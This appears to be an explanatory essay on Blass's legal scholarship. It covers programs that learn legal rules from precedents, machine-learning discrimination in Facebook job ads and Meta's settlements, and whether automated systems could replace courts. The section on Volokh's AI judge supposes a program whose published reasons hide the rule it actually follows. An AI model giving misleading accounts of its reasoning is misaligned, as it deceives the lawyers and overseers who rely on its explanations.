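Blass and Forbus leave out the scores for two weaker language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and for runs that presented the cases in random order. The runs they report used an order chosen by hand to put similar cases together, and did slightly but not significantly better than the random-order runs.

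On one try, learned rules scored significantly higher than every other method except the two most lenient versions of analogy to generalizations. But a rejected claim counts as correct whenever no rule applies, so an empty set of rules would score 29. On upheld claims, where a correct answer requires a rule to apply, the rules got 23 of 71 right, the same as legalBERT. legalBERT's task was easier because it only had to choose from a list, whereas the rules had to establish who did what to whom.

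In the dissertation, Blass also tested rules built from the older method's generalizations, including the trespass generalizations, which all lacked required facts. These rules scored 48, getting fewer upheld claims right (19) but all 29 rejected ones. The total score is therefore a poor measure of whether the program has learned the law. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that the scores on rejected claims may be inflated.

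The experiment doesn't settle the dispute between rules and analogy either. The rule program tries everything it has learned at once, while the analogy programs must first retrieve the right case. When the analogy programs get six tries, most of the rules' advantage disappears, which suggests that retrieval caused much of the gap. Pure analogy decided 17 claims correctly on its first try, and 11 of those decisions relied on a case that the program had not merged with any other. That gives some support to Weinreb's view that judges need individual cases as well as the rules drawn from them.

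### Errors in language and work done by hand

Some failures arose in the language system, before any legal reasoning. In *Marks v. Custom Aluminum*, a boss hit an employee and injured the employee's arm. The system recorded the injured arm but not that injuring someone's arm injures the person, or that the blow was an attack. It also labelled the boss's role "doneBy", while the battery rule used "performedBy". The rule therefore failed to apply. The same mismatch of labels explains many of the CASI generalizations that were missing one fact.

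Blass found the *Marks* error with a version of the program that generates arguments for each side. If no rule applies, it looks for the fewest added facts that would make one apply and presents them as the plaintiff's argument. In *Marks*, the facts it proposed adding were already true. The program produced arguments for 58 of the 100 claims. Its defenses were weaker because it selected the point to deny at random, and it sometimes denied that a piece of land was real estate.

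The translations needed substantial correction. In the raw output for *Amos v. State*, in which a police officer shot a dog in its owner's arms, the officer, the owner and the emergency number 911 are a single individual that threatens itself, and the yard where the owner heard noises is a unit of length. The cleaned version separates the three and makes the yard a backyard. Blass reports writing no case facts directly in logic, but choosing word meanings and deciding which words refer to the same person were manual steps.

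The commonsense rules also contained some of the legal analysis. Blass avoided any inference that an opinion treated as a matter of law, but admits that the line is hard to draw. In *Amos*, the system infers from the shooting that the officer threatened the owner. Blass's list for assault has only three facts: a threat, the person who makes it and the person threatened. As in the experiments on moral dilemmas, the program learned from descriptions that already contained the decisive category.

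The sample was small, with only five rejected assault claims, and Blass had selected every case partly for its similarity to another. The program could also use later decisions to decide earlier ones, which no court can do. Blass and Forbus planned a test limited to precedents that predated the case being decided.

Blass argues that the method should work in other areas of law without modification, because nobody wrote legal rules into it. The evidence so far covers three torts. Blass collected and simplified more than 100 Illinois contract cases but ran out of time to translate them. Self-defense requires two steps, finding a wrong and then excusing it, but the programs reason in one. Blass left out negligence, the most common tort claim, because it depends on what a jury considers reasonable. Statutes were too complex for the language system.

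### Inspectable rules and language models

GPT-J is far weaker than the language models of 2026, so its scores don't show how well a current model would perform. Current models can produce a plain-English rule from an unedited opinion. They could do much of the simplification, which Blass and Forbus had already suggested using a language model for. A fair comparison would need new cases, because the Illinois opinions are public and their outcomes may be in a model's training data.

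Blass's approach still makes answers easier to check. A language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion, whereas Blass's approach reaches its conclusion by applying the learned rule. A lawyer who reads the trespass rule above can see that it ignores permission and would wrongly count a guest as a trespasser. A language model could also propose rules from precedents for a logic program to apply.

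Inspection requires someone to translate the facts into logic, and only a person who reads logic can check the result. Making predictions easier to explain can also make them less accurate. Blass describes a 2019 study of about 16,000 internet domain name disputes in which Karl Branting and colleagues tagged the kinds of fact that mattered, so users could see what led to a prediction. A model trained on the raw text predicted outcomes better than one trained on the tags.

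## Discriminatory advertising algorithms and automated courts

A model can predict well even when nobody can tell what it relies on. Blass first treated this opacity as a legal problem in a 2019 Note, *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination*, about systems that determine who sees a job advertisement. The Note focuses on sex discrimination and on Facebook.

### How an advertising system relearns sex

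Until 2019, Facebook made advertisers choose whether men, women or everyone would see an ad. It then settled several lawsuits and agreed to end this choice for job, housing and credit ads. It also agreed to stop targeting these ads by zip code, or by interests that stand in for traits protected by discrimination law. Researchers had found, for example, that targeting people interested in the brand Marie Claire produced an audience that was 90% female.

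Blass argues that removing such variables does not remove the information they carry. Living in Northampton, Massachusetts, near the women's college Smith, and being 18 to 22 years old may together indicate that someone is a woman, though neither fact does so alone. A pizzeria there could ask Facebook to find people who resemble its customers and get a mostly female audience without anyone mentioning sex. If it opened a branch in Amherst, where the colleges are coeducational, and used the same customer list to target job ads, Facebook would steer the ads away from many eligible men.

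A neural network can find far more complicated combinations. It learns by adjusting numerical weights until its predictions match the outcomes in its training data. Several patterns may fit those outcomes, and engineers cannot easily tell which one the network has learned. Blass illustrates this with seven job candidates.

| Candidate | Qualifications held | Got an interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced degree, work experience | Yes |
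| 2 | Advanced degree | No |
| 3 | Work experience, references | Yes |
| 4 | All three | Yes |
| 5 | References | No |
| 6 | None | No |
| 7 | Work experience, references | Yes |

The company wants to interview anyone with at least two qualifications. The data fit that rule, but they fit "interview anyone with work experience" equally well. The two rules give different results only for new candidates, such as someone with a degree and references but no experience.

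If the candidates who got interviews happened to be men, the network could learn to select candidates by sex. Deleting the column for sex would not help if the other columns together predict it. Engineers could not delete the part of the network that represents sex either, because the information is spread across many units. Amazon abandoned a program for screening résumés after this kind of failure. Most of the résumés Amazon received came from men, and the program marked women down even after engineers hid explicit references to gender.

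Engineers can address the problem during training with a technique called bias mitigation. The network learns to predict sex as well as the intended outcome, and training penalizes it for predicting sex correctly. This takes more computation and may reduce accuracy. It also works only if the training data include each person's sex, which a company may not know and people may not want to disclose.

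### Why lawsuits fall short

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by employers and employment agencies. A plaintiff would first have to show that Facebook acts as an employment agency when it places job ads. One test courts have used requires that finding workers be a significant part of the company's business, which might exclude Facebook. Another requires only that the company significantly affect people's access to jobs. Blass favours the second test and assumes for the rest of the Note that Facebook qualifies.

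The plaintiff could then claim disparate treatment, which requires intent. But once Facebook has removed sex from its data, there may be no one who intended to discriminate. The plaintiff could instead claim disparate impact, which requires proof that a neutral practice affects groups unequally. Under one common test, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's rate indicates a disparity. If an ad reached 10% of qualified men and 7% of qualified women, the ratio would be 0.7 and the ad would fail the test.

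Those figures are hard to get because users see only their own ads, and the company holds the records of who else saw them. A court will order the company to disclose its records only after the plaintiff states a plausible claim, which may depend on those records. The plaintiff must also identify the practice that caused the disparity. The company can reply that it has no other way to place ads for billions of users, and the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory method exists.

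Blass considers several ways to adapt the law. Pauline Kim proposes letting plaintiffs challenge unequal results without identifying the faulty practice, and giving them earlier access to company records. Blass thinks this suits hiring, where the applicants form a clear comparison group, better than advertising, where the group might include every user. The American Civil Liberties Union compared Facebook's tool for finding similar people to word-of-mouth hiring, which courts have found discriminatory when employees in a mostly white workforce tell their friends about vacancies. Blass doubts that a court would accept the comparison, since the people who see the ad may have no connection to the original group.

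Stephanie Bornstein offers two theories. One treats what the network has learned as a stereotype, so the plaintiff does not have to show how the company treated anyone else. The plaintiff must still prove that the network relied on the stereotype, and the network's workings are hard to inspect. Blass finds the other theory, reckless discrimination, more promising. An employer that knew of a well-documented risk of bias and ignored established ways to reduce it would be liable much as if it had intended the result. The employer would also find it harder to use the defence of business necessity.

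These changes would help people who have already suffered discrimination, but Blass argues that they would not reliably prevent it, because even engineers who take every precaution cannot be sure how a network will treat new people until they deploy it. After a plaintiff wins, the court can leave the system running or order an expensive replacement that may discriminate too. Blass sees a similar weakness in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require companies to assess their own systems. The bill did not require tests on new data or help developers whose data were inadequate.

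### The Recordkeeper

As a remedy, Blass proposes an organization called the Recordkeeper, which would hold a large, representative database of information about real people, including their sex, race and religion. It would pay volunteers a small amount to be included. Developers would train their systems on one part of the database, and the Recordkeeper would test the finished systems on another part that developers had never used. Encryption would let a system learn from the records without its engineers seeing or copying them. Blass prefers a new government agency, funded by user fees after the initial cost, but would accept a non-profit or an industry consortium.

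The database would raise privacy concerns. Blass argues that one well-guarded database is safer than copies held by many companies, and he would forbid the Recordkeeper from sharing records with anyone, including the government. Still, a single database would be an attractive target, and volunteers might not trust a government agency to keep its records from the rest of the government. People who sell their data may also differ from those who refuse, which would make the database less representative.

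Companies could ignore a voluntary Recordkeeper, although Blass suggests that some would want its approval for marketing, as builders want environmental certificates. Developers would also have to collect the specialized data that an advertising system needs, such as what users click on, from the same volunteers. Blass is unclear about the Recordkeeper's powers. It could block a system that developers cannot make non-discriminatory, yet Blass also writes that a biased system could go ahead if its developers had taken every reasonable step.

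Blass concedes the most serious limit, which is that more data remove accidental patterns but leave those caused by real inequality. Amazon's applicants were mostly men for historical reasons, and a network trained on an accurate record of an unequal job market would learn the same bias. Bias mitigation would have to correct that, whatever the size of the database.

Blass also argues for strict advertising rules on economic grounds. Showing an ad to a few more people costs far less than interviewing or hiring the wrong person, so platforms and advertisers can afford to meet a higher standard than employers can when hiring.

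### Meta's settlements and the retreat from disparate impact

Blass warned that Facebook's 2019 settlement might not prevent discrimination. When the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022, it said the earlier settlement had not covered the delivery of ads by machine learning, according to Claims Journal (2022).

Meta settled that case in June 2022. It stopped using one audience-finding tool for housing ads, paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum at the time, and built a Variance Reduction System to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw the ads. The Justice Department's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five compliance reports by an outside firm, Guidehouse, from June 2023 to October 2024. When the two sides agreed on targets for the system, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

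The settlement required the new system only for housing ads. ProPublica reported that Meta said it would also use the system for job and credit ads. For job seekers, the subject of the Note, the change therefore depended on a company promise. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

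Legal pressure made Meta redesign its system even though there was no national database, which challenges Blass's view. But the redesign took a federal investigation and more than three years from the first government charge. The settlement also included regular outside checks, similar to the testing Blass wanted from the Recordkeeper. An agreed target for reducing disparities does not show that Meta has eliminated them.

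Federal agencies have since turned against disparate-impact liability, which requires no proof of intent. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, released an opinion on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office would limit this liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A network that relearned sex by accident would probably not meet that standard. The office would also make business necessity easier to prove and require stronger evidence that the practice itself caused the disparity, which Blass already considered very hard to show.

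The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to end employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, a plan that Morrissette (2026) urged readers to oppose in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. The plan would leave the government with less demographic data, while Blass's remedy depends on collecting more. That summer the FTC, which would have enforced the 2019 bill, also abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

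None of these steps repeals Title VII. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding automated employment systems to account. She points to the basic question of whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Private plaintiffs also continue to sue. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees alleged that the company had used AI to choose people for layoffs and had disproportionately selected those on medical or family leave. Their complaint refers to disparate impact, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026) in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions. Cases over job ads will be harder to bring without federal investigators because, unlike employees who know they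 have lost their jobs, someone who never saw an ad may not know there is anything to sue over.

### When a computer replaces part of a court

The 2022 article *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* applies a similar concern with hidden effects to the courts. Blass argues that people, including those who never take part in a case, rely on courts for more than decisions and the reasons behind them. This challenges a common assumption among scholars that a program could replace part of a court if it reached the same decisions for the same reasons.

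The argument begins with behavioral equivalence, the test of whether an observer can tell two systems apart. Suppose one program adds 47 and 85 digit by digit, as children do. Another keeps adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second until it reaches 132 and 0. Both print 132, so they are equivalent to a user who sees only the answer, but not to a programmer who notices that the first takes three operations and the second takes 85.

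Courts can be the observer. They detect errors mainly through appeals, so on this view a difference matters only if it could have led to a reversal under the old system. Denying a defendant the chance to object to evidence might count, but a harmless error, which an appeal court finds did not affect the result, would not. For example, if a judge tells a jury to apply too high a standard of guilt and it convicts anyway, the conviction stands. Courts would therefore see a program that multiplied harmless errors as equivalent to one that made none.

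Other people would notice more. Litigants care whether they get a hearing, even when they have no grounds for appeal. Journalists, unions, companies and voters watch the courts for their own reasons. Blass treats them all as a single observer, society at large, which notices everything, even the coffee in the jury waiting room. No replacement can therefore be equivalent for everyone.

This conclusion is nearly true by definition, because equivalence fails if even one person notices a difference. Blass accepts that a court may change its coffee and that some observers, such as racist organizations, deserve no weight. The method helps identify who will feel a change, but not how much each person's interest should count.

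### Four tradeoffs and the prison yard

For practical decisions, Blass sorts the effects of a change into four kinds of tradeoff.

| Tradeoff | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational access | What people can learn from the court | A program replaces a grand jury, so no juror can publicly dispute a prosecutor's account |
| Process | How people take part | A filing system misreads handwritten papers from people without lawyers |
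| Reasoning | How the court reaches a conclusion | A program calculates a probability of guilt |
| Outcome | What the court decides | A new system reduces racial disparities in sentencing |

A change can improve one part of a legal system and damage another. Some courts adopted software that predicts reoffending to make better bail decisions, but the company that made it kept its method secret, so defendants and judges could not learn why it rated someone as dangerous.

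Blass illustrates the reasoning tradeoff with the example of grainy footage showing 25 prisoners in a yard, where 24 beat a guard to death and one tries to stop them. If prosecutors charge one of the prisoners at random, the probability that he is guilty is 96%, above the 90% that judges in one survey generally equated with proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But Blass argues that a verdict based only on a defendant's presence in the yard would not look like justice.

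The calculation gives the same 96% for every prisoner. A program that convicts at 90% would convict all 25, including the one who tried to save the guard, and a program that convicts at 97% would free all 24 killers. No threshold can separate the killers from the other prisoner without evidence about what each person did.

The other tradeoffs could arise in the same case. If a jury would have acquitted for lack of individual evidence, the program changes the outcome. If the program takes no testimony, the innocent prisoner loses the chance to explain, which changes the process. If it publishes only a percentage, the public learns less than it would from a trial.

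Blass considers some changes, such as removing racial disparities, good reasons to automate part of a court, and wants policymakers to choose them deliberately after looking for side effects. But Blass would oppose using the precedent program from the doctoral research as a judge, because it gives the parties no way to shape its analysis and might not reach the same results as people. HYPO and Horty's model would also need changes to give litigants the role they have now.

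### Volokh's persuasive judge

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is much more willing to let machines decide cases. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions, whatever process produces them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human judge's do, Volokh considers the program good enough to do the job.

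The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion scored highest for persuasiveness. If the opinion for the plaintiff scored 0.7 and the opinion for the defendant scored 0.6, the plaintiff would win. Fact-finding would need a separate test, using cases in which the organizers know the truth.

Volokh would start with programs that draft opinions for human judges and let them decide cases only after they had proved reliable. Businesses could also try them in private arbitration. AI judges would be cheaper and quicker, and testers could check them for prejudice by rerunning the same case with a party's race changed, which they cannot reliably do with a human judge. Volokh accepts that AI judges would generally require constitutional amendments and that hacking is a serious risk.

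Blass replies that an argument can persuade people and still be wrong. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of hearing lawyers argue, but Blass cites research in which people put little effort into checking whether a persuasive message was valid. If the panel misses a logical error, the program passes the test and may then decide real cases wrongly.

Blass also objects that the program's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Suppose it rules against visitors whenever the landowner is a company, but its opinion in one case gives the plausible reason that the visitor lacked permission. In the next case, a visitor who had permission loses to another company, and the program gives another persuasive reason. Lawyers who relied on the first opinion would have learned the wrong rule, which is a serious problem in a system built on precedent.

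Volokh accepts that a machine's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones but considers human judges no better, since they often cannot tell why they believed a witness or used their discretion in a certain way. Blass's objection assumes that human judges do not disguise their grounds, and it is weaker if they often do. Volokh's method of changing one fact and rerunning the case could expose some hidden rules, but only if testers thought to change the right fact.

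In 2022 Blass thought that programs might soon write opinions that even experts would take for a judge's, but that close reading would reveal faults in their reasoning and fact-finding. Blass added that readers might forgive such faults in a human judge but not in a computer. Blass based this partly on criticism of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 and so a poor guide to current systems.

Scholars have recently turned to where courts should use these systems. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath propose a way to identify the parts of a court's work where high-performing models would not violate due process, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Courts increasingly rely on AI for a variety of tasks, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Nathalie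 Smuha argues there that generative AI could strengthen or weaken judges' imagination and their attention to the individuals before them, depending on its design and use.

That growing use does not show whether Blass's prediction was right, and neither abstract reports a test of machine-written opinions. Volokh's blind contest would measure only whether the opinions are persuasive. To test the prediction, reviewers would also have to check the facts and logic of opinions by both machines and human judges against the case record.
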